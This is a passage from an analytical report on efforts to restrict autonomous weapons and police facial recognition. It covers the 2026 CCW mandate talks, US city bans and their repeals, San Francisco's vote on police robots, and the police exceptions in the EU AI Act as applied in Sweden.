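| Soon afterwards | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | The result might not be wholly binding |
| Later still | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption had gone |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentioned binding elements |
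| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Supporters of a treaty first gave up on making it legally binding. At 2 a.m. they still had a commitment to negotiate and a statement of what the instrument would contain, but Russia reportedly objected to both. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The conference adopted the final wording just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

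Under the consensus rule, any one of the 98 states could have blocked this text, including those in the majority. Stop Killer Robots had told governments beforehand to reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". In 2011 about fifty governments blocked a weak CCW protocol on cluster munitions, but they already had their own convention and lost nothing when the talks failed. The states in Geneva had no treaty to fall back on. Frederico Meyer, the ambassador of Brazil, one of seven countries pressing for a one-year deadline, said on the Friday that delegates could not leave "with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

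### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting provisions and then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST. The wording leaves delegates free to propose prohibitions. The group's task has grown at each stage, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to an instrument.

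Losing the word "protocol" that night probably matters more than losing "negotiate". The UN has used "elaborate" for talks that were always meant to produce a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly voted, on a Russian proposal, to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention in 2024. Unlike that committee, the expert group does not know what kind of document it is writing, and an objector can refuse its text, then refuse to make it binding, and finally refuse to adopt the result. The 2028 deadline is also weak, because if it passes without agreement, the objectors keep the situation they prefer.

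The foreign ministry of Switzerland, which held the presidency, called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ministry argued that the agreement proved progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate mandate for a binding instrument. It also acknowledged that the main work was still to be done, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could also see the glass as half empty.

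The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, who led the nuclear ban campaign and now runs Lex International, complained of another two years' delay. The Swiss argument is sound about what was possible at the conference, where the alternative was probably no mandate at all. But it rests on the assumption that the talks should stay in that forum, which the critics dispute.

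### Why nobody has led an exit

Canada, on landmines, and Norway, on cluster munitions, each invited willing states to meet outside the CCW as soon as talks there failed, and about 50 governments came to each first meeting. Roughly twice as many governments appear to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but for years after the CCW talks on them failed in 2021, no government made a similar offer.

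In its 2022 report, Human Rights Watch said a group of states could start an independent process, as Canada and Norway did, or the General Assembly could open negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban. The hosts of an independent process could again limit full participation to governments that accept the aim. Every UN member may take part in General Assembly negotiations, which would give the result more legitimacy as a global agreement, but opponents could also join and try to weaken it. Either process could allow decisions by majority vote. The Assembly has already held consultations on autonomous weapons, in New York in May 2025, so governments would not need to introduce the subject there.

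The report argues that the three earlier treaties succeeded because the participating states shared a purpose, decided by vote, set an ambitious deadline and included NGOs and survivors. It recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. All three precedents have those features, but they were chosen after they had succeeded, and the report counts adopting a strong treaty as success. By that measure, the nuclear ban succeeded as much as the landmine ban, although it has not eliminated any warheads.

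One likely reason for the delay is that the CCW has never failed as plainly on autonomous weapons as it did on mines. CCW states finished the mines protocol in 1996, which left campaigners with nothing more to wait for. On autonomous weapons they have kept renewing the talks, usually with slightly better wording, so a cautious foreign ministry can always argue for one more round. The UN and the ICRC, which might have encouraged governments to negotiate outside the CCW, also pointed them towards Geneva. In August 2026 the two organisations said that the review conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

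Another reason is that there is no obvious host. Norway still asks for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", but within the CCW. Austria is the most likely leader. An Austrian diplomat drafted the landmine treaty, and Austria has led the General Assembly resolutions and hosted the Vienna conference. But of the seven states that pressed hardest for a treaty, only Belgium belongs to NATO. Larger supporters such as France and Germany may care more about having the United States and Russia in the talks than about finishing quickly. Governments that left the mine treaty because of Russia would also hesitate to accept limits on drones that Russia rejects. An independent process might therefore begin with far fewer than 98 states.

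The November result has strengthened the case for leaving the CCW. Before the conference, Belgium warned that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in it, and Løvold now argues that governments serious about the issue must pursue it elsewhere. Campaigners made most of the public calls for a new process in the first days after 21 November. Rauf, speaking to Deen for an article published on 24 November, treated a new "Oslo Process" as something governments might still start. He thought this would depend on whether the 2027–2028 talks produce meaningful results and, if not, on whether the majority has the will to leave. If governments wait for those results, armies will have about two more years to build autonomy into weapons they already use.

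## Facial recognition and armed police robots in American cities

Between 2019 and 2021, while diplomats in Geneva kept renewing their talks on autonomous weapons, about twenty American cities banned their police from using facial recognition. The software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for stored pictures. Stop Killer Robots places this technology on the same spectrum as autonomous weapons. Like the ICBL, the campaigners won with broad coalitions and one short demand, but most of them belonged to the civil liberties movement and had been organising in their own cities for years.

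### Local roots

In 2013 Oakland, California, was quietly building a surveillance centre that would combine more than 700 cameras with licence plate readers and facial recognition. That June Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much data the agency collected about ordinary people. Hofer (2016) recalls in *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork* that he joined a new local privacy group the day after he read about the centre. Its members filled council meetings, and the history of the FBI and the Oakland police spying on the Black Panthers in the city helped their case. In early 2014 the council limited the centre to the port and barred it from using facial recognition.

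The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted cities to debate surveillance equipment before buying it. Its California branches drafted a model ordinance that gives residents and elected officials a say over each new surveillance tool, according to ACLU of Southern California's *ACLU launches CA campaign to curb surveillance*. In September 2016 the ACLU began promoting such laws across the country, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Cambridge passes law requiring community control of police surveillance*. When Dayton and Detroit passed theirs, the ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow counted 21 of these laws, covering more than 17 million people.

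San Francisco was the first American city to ban facial recognition. The ban was part of an ordinance that requires every city department to report its surveillance technology and get approval for it. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, wrote the ordinance, and the board passed it on 14 May 2019. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ban to the false arrest of Denise Green, a Black driver whom officers pulled from her car at gunpoint after a licence plate reader misidentified it.

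More than twenty groups backed the law, none of them a disarmament organisation. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists them, including Color of Change, the Coalition on Homelessness, the Transgender Law Center, a Muslim civil rights group and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power. According to ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco*, the campaign grew out of the ACLU's earlier work in the region, and the ACLU then made it a model for other cities.

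Racial justice organising gave the bans a second push. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, an existing coalition there decided to focus on facial recognition, partly because many people feared police were using it to identify protesters. On 12 February 2021 the city council voted unanimously for a ban, as Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* reported.

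The local bans therefore only resemble the landmine campaign. American civil rights groups had been building coalitions and publicising victims long before 1992, so these campaigners had no need to learn those methods from the ICBL. They also did not use its more unusual methods, such as forming a core group of governments or moving negotiations to another forum, because a city council already decides by majority.

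### Links to the disarmament campaigns

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that had supported the San Francisco law, started a national campaign for a ban on 9 July 2019. Its deputy director, Evan Greer, compared the situation to having a chance to stop nuclear and biological weapons before anyone had made them. The group also rejected calls by Amazon, Microsoft and Google for regulation as an "industry trap", according to Common Dreams' *'We Need to Ban It Entirely'*.

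Greer was arguing for a preventive ban, and Human Rights Watch prefers bans to regulation for some of the same reasons. But Greer's comparison with nuclear weapons is not evidence that the group took its approach from the weapons campaigns. Veterans of those campaigns usually cite weapons that governments did ban, such as landmines or blinding lasers, rather than nuclear weapons, which governments built by the thousand. It was also too late for a ban on facial recognition to be preventive. Days earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported that the FBI and immigration officers were using the technology to search state driving licence databases.

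Amnesty International has a firmer connection to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It sat on the campaign's steering committee, as the law firm McLane Middleton noted in 2021. In January of that year, Amnesty launched "Ban the Scan", a global campaign against facial recognition that began in New York City. A city can forbid its own departments to use a technology, but Amnesty International UK's *Call to Ban Facial Recognition Technology that amplifies racist policing* asks for a total ban on the "use, development, production, and sale" of facial recognition for mass surveillance by government agencies, and on exports. The Mine Ban Treaty covers the same stages, from development to transfer.

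The organisational overlap makes Ban the Scan at least partly a transplanted campaign, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Amnesty had campaigned on policing and the arms trade for decades and could have come up with this list without help from the killer robots coalition. In its launch statement, it cited the bans in Boston, Portland and San Francisco as precedents and did not mention weapons treaties. Roughly 18 cities had acted by then, so Amnesty was joining a campaign that others had started.

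To gather evidence, Amnesty also invited New Yorkers to send comments on the police department's use of the technology and planned to have volunteers map the cameras that could support facial recognition. In June 2021, after American cities had taken up the issue, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, both members of Stop Killer Robots, helped draft a call for a global ban on biometric surveillance that enables mass or discriminatory monitoring. More than 200 organisations and experts supported it. Work on facial recognition also influenced the campaign against autonomous weapons, which was adding the technology to its own case under the name of digital dehumanisation.

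### The first bans

Somerville, Oakland and Brookline followed San Francisco with bans in 2019, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigned for them. Boston and Portland, Oregon, did the same in 2020. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police*, a 2021 Associated Press report published in The Star, found that at least seven states had also limited government use of the technology. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM stopped or paused selling it to police in June 2020.

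San Francisco's police gave up little under the first ban, just as the Pentagon had given up little when it accepted the ban on blinding lasers. The police said they did not use facial recognition, Police Magazine reported, and Peskin's office accepted some of their amendments to the ordinance. The officers' union still opposed it, and Peskin received many identical emails from the union's supporters, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*.

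A ban on a technology the police do not use can still matter later. During the protests of summer 2020, San Francisco's police watched demonstrators through hundreds of private cameras without the approval that the ordinance required. The ACLU credits the ban with stopping them from scanning the crowd's faces as well. They might not have done so anyway, but New York's police had the technology and used it on Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. On 7 August 2020 dozens of officers came to his flat and accused him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. One of them was holding a facial recognition report that matched him to an Instagram photograph. They left after he broadcast the siege online and a crowd gathered.

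In June 2019 the ACLU and more than 60 other groups asked Congress for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition by police and immigration officers. Sympathetic members introduced bills, but none became law.

### Errors and wrongful arrests

The campaigners' best-known evidence concerned error rates. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found a similar pattern in the separate task of matching faces to names, where many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

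This evidence is dated, because the top-ranked algorithms in NIST's latest tests show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. A police department may be using an older or worse algorithm. But an argument that depends on software being biased gets weaker as engineers improve the software. Rosert and Sauer expected the same to happen to legal arguments against autonomous weapons.

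The campaign group Fight for the Future said that facial recognition programs misidentify suspects up to 98 per cent of the time, while manufacturers advertise accuracy above 99 per cent. Both figures can be right if the first is the share of alerts that are wrong and the second is the share of all faces judged correctly. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, ten of them wanted, and the software recognises all ten but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alerts and ten correct ones, so about 91 per cent of its alerts will be wrong even though it judged 99.9 per cent of faces correctly.

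American detectives mostly use facial recognition software to search a database for the faces most similar to a picture of an unknown suspect. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) calls this function "investigation". The program can return lookalikes even if the culprit is not in the database. Police then often put the lookalike's photograph in a line-up beside people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness picks the lookalike. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that happened this way.

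In other cases an officer compared the two pictures. Around 2020, an investigator at an American bank sent a photograph of a suspected fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Detectives in Maryland thought the two women looked alike. Williams had never been to Maryland, but the detectives did not check this, and they did not tell the court that the lead came from facial recognition. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. The detectives had not run the search themselves, so a ban would have protected her only if it had also covered results that police receive from others.

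Williams was the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list when it published her case in April 2026. Others on the list looked noticeably different from the suspects. Porcha Woodruff of Detroit was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams of New York was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Most of those arrested were Black. Shortly after the ACLU's publication, reporters found another case, a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail and lost his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

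The fifteen or so known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of facial recognition searches, which exceeded 22,000 between 2016 and 2019 in New York City alone. But the list is a minimum, because defendants who never learn of a search cannot complain about it. After so many other cases, it is hard to maintain that the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 was an isolated mistake, as police and their supporters first described it.

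Victims did not start the wave of bans, however, since thirteen of the fourteen arrests on the list took place after San Francisco's vote. Nine have taken place since the start of 2022, by which time cities had stopped passing bans. The arrests have instead led to narrower rules. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit's police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) notes that several states now forbid police to rely solely on a match for an arrest. Such rules treat facial recognition as the police also describe it, as a fallible tool that detectives should use carefully.

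The case for a total ban has always included another argument, made by Fight for the Future, that facial recognition makes it possible to monitor a whole population automatically. Better software strengthens this argument, since a perfectly accurate program would have been more useful to the officers outside Ingram's door.

### Repeal and evasion

The bans came under pressure when violent crime rose. According to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), homicide reports in New Orleans were 67 per cent higher over two years than over the previous two, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, asked the council to repeal its ban because "technology is needed to solve these crimes". The ban cannot explain much of the rise, since killings increased across the country and the count included months before the ban took effect. But councillors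 who wanted to be seen acting on murder found it hard to refuse the police a tool.

The police case for facial recognition is strongest when investigators have a picture but no name. Supporters credit the technology with helping to find missing children, traffickers and killers. A search is quick, and detectives are supposed to treat the result as a tip to check. The Security Industry Association says the public hears little about the successes. Critics argue that detectives too often skip the checking and that the wider danger outweighs the benefit, though few deny that some searches solve crimes.

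Several governments accepted the police's argument, including Virginia and California. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* covers Virginia's reversal, and CPO Magazine reported that California's state senate had failed to make a temporary ban permanent.

| Place | Original restriction | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Near-total state ban on police use | The state allowed searches in child sex crime cases in 2021 |
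| Virginia | Ban on use by local police, 2021 | The state replaced it in 2022 with rules that allow broad use |
| New Orleans | City ban, December 2020 | The council overturned it in July 2022 |
| California | Temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras | It expired at the end of 2022 |
| San Francisco | City ban, 2019 | It stands, but a lawsuit accuses the city of breaking it |
| Austin | City ban with exceptions | It stands, but police asked a neighbouring force for searches |

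Police in some other cities had outside agencies run facial recognition searches for them, which they considered allowed under their bans. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that Austin's officers sent 13 requests to a suburban force, some of which led to arrests. San Francisco's officers had a regional intelligence centre and the police of nearby Daly City run searches, none of them successful. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) recounts a dispute in Northampton, Massachusetts, between the police chief and the ACLU over whether the city's ban covered results from outside agencies. EFF recommends that cities also ban the use of information derived from the technology, though enforcing such a ban still depends on someone finding out about the request.

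San Francisco has moved furthest from its earlier reputation. In early 2022 Mayor London Breed proposed a ballot measure with large exceptions to the ordinance, then withdrew it after nearly three dozen groups objected. Later that year the board voted 7 to 4 to give police live access to private cameras, although campaigners got the scheme cut to a 15-month trial. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, a measure backed by Breed that made it easier for police to use cameras and drones. It won 60 per cent of the vote, according to Wired's *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition* (2024). Later that year Hofer's organisation, Secure Justice, sued the city over alleged violations of the ordinance, including the facial recognition ban, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that the case is ongoing. In July 2026 the local outlet 48 Hills described the ban as ineffectual in *What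 happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026).

About twenty local bans on police use of facial recognition were in force in 2026. Yu and Wessler report bans in more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions. EFF lists 17 places but says its list is incomplete, and New Orleans no longer belongs on it. In December 2025 the Security Industry Association counted 23 local jurisdictions and 13 states with laws on facial recognition, but some of these laws only set conditions. No state has a complete ban, and the local bans cover a small minority of the roughly 18,000 police forces in the United States.

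Campaigners have started to win again since then, though usually through weaker measures. Milwaukee's police had neighbouring forces run facial recognition searches for them in 18 investigations, without any internal procedure, and wanted to exchange 2.5 million booking photographs for access to a company's software. At a five-hour public meeting on 5 February 2026, a member of the city's police commission got a senior officer to admit that the practice was continuing. The chief banned it the next day. Morales and Gutierrez (2026), in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*, credit the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civic association called the Milwaukee Turners, and Black and immigrant groups. Because the ban is the chief's order, he could lift it just as quickly, and his department still thinks the technology is useful and intends to write a policy on it.

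Many local groups have meanwhile begun campaigning against cameras that read licence plates. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) cites a count of three places a day halting contracts with Flock, the best-known supplier, over a month that summer. On 16 November San Diego's council dropped its surveillance cameras too (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*).

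### New York

Nearly six years after Amnesty chose New York as the first target of Ban the Scan, the city's police still use facial recognition. The coalition now has 27 member organisations, with Amnesty and Fight for the Future on its steering committee. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four state bills and two city bills that legislators have not passed.

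The most likely reason is that New York's police had more to lose. They had their own facial recognition unit and ran thousands of searches a year, while San Francisco's department said it ran none. This heavy use gave New York's campaigners more harm to point to than San Francisco's had, including the siege of Ingram's flat, but it also gave the police a stronger reason to resist.

New Yorkers have won smaller restrictions. In 2019 tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised complex in Brooklyn, objected to their landlord's plan to replace their key fobs with facial recognition, and he abandoned it that November. Most of the tenants were Black, and many were women, the groups for whom researchers had found the highest error rates. The landlord's decision did not bind other landlords. In December 2020 the state adopted a limited ban on facial recognition in schools.

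Recent campaigning has concentrated on private businesses, which are easier to oppose than the police. The owner of Madison Square Garden, James Dolan, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers involved in litigation against the venue. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that sponsors of a bill to bar businesses from scanning customers' faces announced in August 2026 that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and a majority of the council supported it. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes companion proposals that cover residential buildings, which would give other tenants what the Brooklyn tenants won. In November the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, another leader of the coalition, was still calling for the ban on scanning customers, which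 would not affect the police.

### San Francisco's police robots

A dispute in San Francisco also used the name of the weapons campaign. A California law, AB 481, requires police to publish a list of their military-style equipment and get elected officials to approve rules for its use. In 2022 the San Francisco police proposed rules that would let them kill with remote-controlled robots, which could carry explosives to a suspect. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. In the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the chief, William Scott, described the robots as a last resort at a time of mass violence. Officers cited the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as an example of when they might need one.

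The policy needed a second vote, normally a formality. EFF organised a letter against it, which 44 groups had signed by 5 December, including the ACLU of Northern California, the local service workers' union SEIU 1021 and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation. That day Dean Preston and Hillary Ronen, two of the supervisors who had voted no, held a rally on the steps of City Hall, as San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* reported. The city's public defender also wrote to the board. On 6 December, after five supervisors had changed sides within a week, the board voted 8 to 3 to forbid deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

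The opposition had little to do with international disarmament. EFF called the gathering a "Stop Killer Robots rally", but accounts of that week by EFF, the ACLU and the news site Mission Local credit local organisers. Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warned on 28 November that autonomous weapons had disastrous implications for policing, but it was part of a magazine debate about whether to ban such weapons in general. The Quaker committee, which had spent months opposing the proposal, comes closest to linking the local opposition to the disarmament campaign. But its own explanation, which the ACLU of Northern California published as *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, concerns the militarisation of American police and the public hearings that AB 481 made compulsory.

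The robots were not autonomous weapons either, because an officer would have steered each one and decided whether to kill. The policy would therefore have met the requirement of meaningful human control. Opponents mainly cited the record of the police. According to the coalition's letter, officers in the United States had killed 1,054 people in the past year, and San Francisco's police were 9.7 times as likely to kill a Black person as a white one, relative to population. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who switched their votes, objected to making state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human". His objection is close to the dignity argument against autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a sniper or a drone pilot.

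The name "killer robots" nevertheless helped opponents. It brought reporters from around the world to a vote on equipment rules and embarrassed supervisors who had to face voters, although Rosert and Sauer thought it invited ridicule at the UN. It also limited what opponents won, because no slogan had made the police's rifles notorious. The rest of the policy, which covered military-style weapons, passed unanimously, and John Lindsay-Poland of the Quaker committee complained that the police had left 375 assault rifles out of it.

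Oakland had recently dropped a similar plan, according to KQED. In San Francisco the restriction has held, at least on paper. In July 2024 the department answered Preston's questions about equipment it wanted for arrests, searches and suspected bombs, writing that it would "not be used as a deadly force option" (San Francisco Police Department, *Response to AB 481 Letter of Inquiry*, 2024). Supervisors review the equipment policy under AB 481, so the police can ask for the power again.

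## Facial recognition in the European Union

American campaigners had to win their bans one city at a time, and the New Orleans council later overturned its ban. In the European Union (EU), campaigners had a chance to ban facial recognition in 27 countries at once, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, was preparing a general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2020 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, launched a coalition called Reclaim Your Face to get a ban into that law.

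The coalition wanted to end what it called biometric mass surveillance, meaning tracking people by their faces or other bodily traits without a specific reason to suspect them. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said she wanted to put public pressure on leaders "so that they can no longer ignore this issue", according to Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. The coalition's members had already fought police cameras in Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Serbia.

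### The petition and the coalition

In January 2021 the coalition opened a European citizens' initiative, an official petition that obliges the Commission to reply formally, though not to propose a law, if a million people sign it. The initiative had 78,092 signatures when it closed on 1 August 2022, according to Pressenza (2024). Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) reports that only 6 of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. The coalition had refused to buy such advertisements because it considers them a form of surveillance. Instead it trained more than 80 volunteers to collect signatures in the streets.

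The coalition grew to 76 organisations from 20 member states. Its members included football supporters, Roma and Sinti groups, LGBTQ+ advocates and a trade union federation. Like the ICBL, it united people with little in common behind a demand for a ban.

Its members also won some disputes in their own countries. In Karlsruhe, the authorities dropped a plan for cameras that would flag unusual behaviour after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained. Serbia and Portugal withdrew draft laws that would have allowed biometric surveillance. After complaints from coalition members, the Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million. The American company had built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online.

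### From the draft to Article 5

The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. According to a presentation by the Council of the EU, the draft banned three practices outright, including social scoring by public authorities, and banned live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The coalition took credit for the police ban, but the Commission had been considering a ban before the petition opened, so the campaign may only have strengthened an existing idea.

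The evidence of its influence on the European Parliament is stronger. In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies called for a ban, and in October the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution also calling for one. In May 2022 coalition members met Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the bill. According to Reclaim Your Face, Tudorache announced after the meeting that he would personally propose a more comprehensive ban. The coalition also acknowledged that he was responding to colleagues in most of the Parliament's political groups, so the meeting alone was probably not decisive.

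That month 53 organisations sent MEPs an open letter, published by ARTICLE 19 (2022), a freedom of expression group that signed it. They asked for three changes to the draft's ban:

- It should bind private companies as well as public authorities.
- It should cover searches of recorded footage as well as live identification.
- It should have no exceptions.

In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a full ban on live biometric surveillance. But it needed the agreement of the member governments, and several wanted more freedom for their police. Negotiators reached a deal that December after three days of talks. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* called the deal a departure from the Parliament's position. The coalition particularly blamed France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics. The Parliament passed the Act in March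 2024. Article 5 contains a general ban on live identification by police, with three exceptions.

The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Regulators had fined Clearview for this practice, and the police exceptions do not apply to the ban.

### Why the procedure mattered

An EU law of this kind needs a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, where ministers represent the member governments. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Russia alone could remove words from the CCW's mandate on autonomous weapons, but an EU government that disliked the ban needed several allies to block it, and they would have had to block the whole AI Act, including the parts they wanted.

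It also helped that the Commission had already started on a law. The petition asking the EU to legislate failed, and without a bill the campaign might have ended there. But MEPs who agreed with the coalition could propose amendments to the Commission's bill.

The same procedure produced the exceptions. The Parliament could not adopt its full ban alone, and MEPs who cared about the rest of the Act had a reason to give way on police powers. Under majority voting, no single government could veto the ban, but campaigners still could not win a result that most governments opposed.

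An EU law is also harder to repeal than a city's. The Commission would have to propose the change and both the Parliament and the Council would have to accept it, whereas New Orleans needed one city council vote.

### What the police may do: a Swedish example

In October 2024 Sweden's national police chief, Petra Lundh, said that her force wanted live facial recognition to deal with a wave of gang shootings and bombings, according to Biometric Update's *Swedish police want to fight crime with live facial recognition*. For example, officers who suspect a man of a gang murder and expect him to pass through Stockholm's central station might want to connect the station's cameras to software that alerts them when it recognises his face.

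The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a system meets four conditions. The system must identify people remotely, without their active involvement. It must work live or with a negligible delay. It must be used in a place open to the public, which can include places that require a ticket. It must also be used for law enforcement. The Stockholm plan meets all four conditions, so the police need an exception.

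The EU's AI Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find someone suspected or convicted of an offence on the Act's list, which includes murder and terrorism, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

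The exceptions do not take effect until a country passes its own law to use them. Sweden's parliament did so in 2026, and the law came into force on 1 July. Even then the officers have several more steps to complete:

1. They must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database.
2. They must obtain a permit from a prosecutor or a court. In an emergency they can start without one, but they must apply within 24 hours.
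3. They must limit the search to the places, times and people that it strictly requires.
4. They must not arrest the man on the software's word alone. The Commission's guidelines say that two trained people should each confirm the match.

After each use they must also notify the national data protection authority and the body that supervises AI products.

| What someone might want to do | Position under the AI Act |
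|---|---|
| Search live for a murder suspect, with a permit | Allowed, if national law provides for it |
| Search live for a shoplifter | Forbidden, because the offence is too minor |
| Scan a demonstration live to find out who attended | Forbidden |
| Search recorded footage for a suspect after a crime | Outside the ban |
| Scan a shop's customers on the shop's own behalf | Outside the ban |

The last two rows show the main gaps that the 53 organisations had asked MEPs to close. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, so their makers and users must follow rules on matters such as human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Until then, data protection law is the main limit on these systems.

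Sweden adopted narrower exceptions than the Act allows. The Act lets police use real-time facial recognition to search for any missing person, but according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, Swedish police can do so only if they suspect that the person is a victim of crime.

Limiting searches to particular people, which the Act requires except in some terrorism cases, also reduces errors. If 50,000 people passed the cameras and the software wrongly matched two different faces once in a million comparisons (an invented rate), police looking for one man would expect one false alert in every twenty such operations. If they were looking for 10,000 people, the software would make 500 million comparisons and produce about 500 false alerts. An Italian police system called SARI Real Time could hold that many faces. Italy's data protection authority declared it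 unlawful in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*.

### The dispute over the exceptions

The coalition was disappointed with the result. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Jakubowska wrote that the bans were "full of holes". Her main complaint was that the Act took a step towards legalising live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. Campaigners had warned since the first draft that a ban with exceptions could become instructions for doing what it was meant to prevent.

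Later events partly support her. Several countries have since passed or drafted laws whose permitted purposes closely follow the exceptions in Article 5. But the Act did not create the demand for these laws. Italian police had acquired SARI before the Commission published its draft, and Swedish police wanted the technology because of gang violence. Earlier EU data protection law already let police process biometric data where this was strictly necessary and national law authorised it. Without Article 5, governments could probably have passed similar laws with fewer limits.

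The governments argue that a few searches are valuable enough to justify the intrusion. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by Springlex, the public interest outweighs the risks in these situations. When the Swedish government proposed its law in 2025, Justice Minister Gunnar Strömmer said that police "must have access to effective tools" against gang crime, according to Protothema's *The Swedish government is promoting a bill* (2025). In Germany, an interior ministry speaker told the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that people cannot be free without mobility and that live detection would help keep stations and airports safe (Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 72-2* (2026)).

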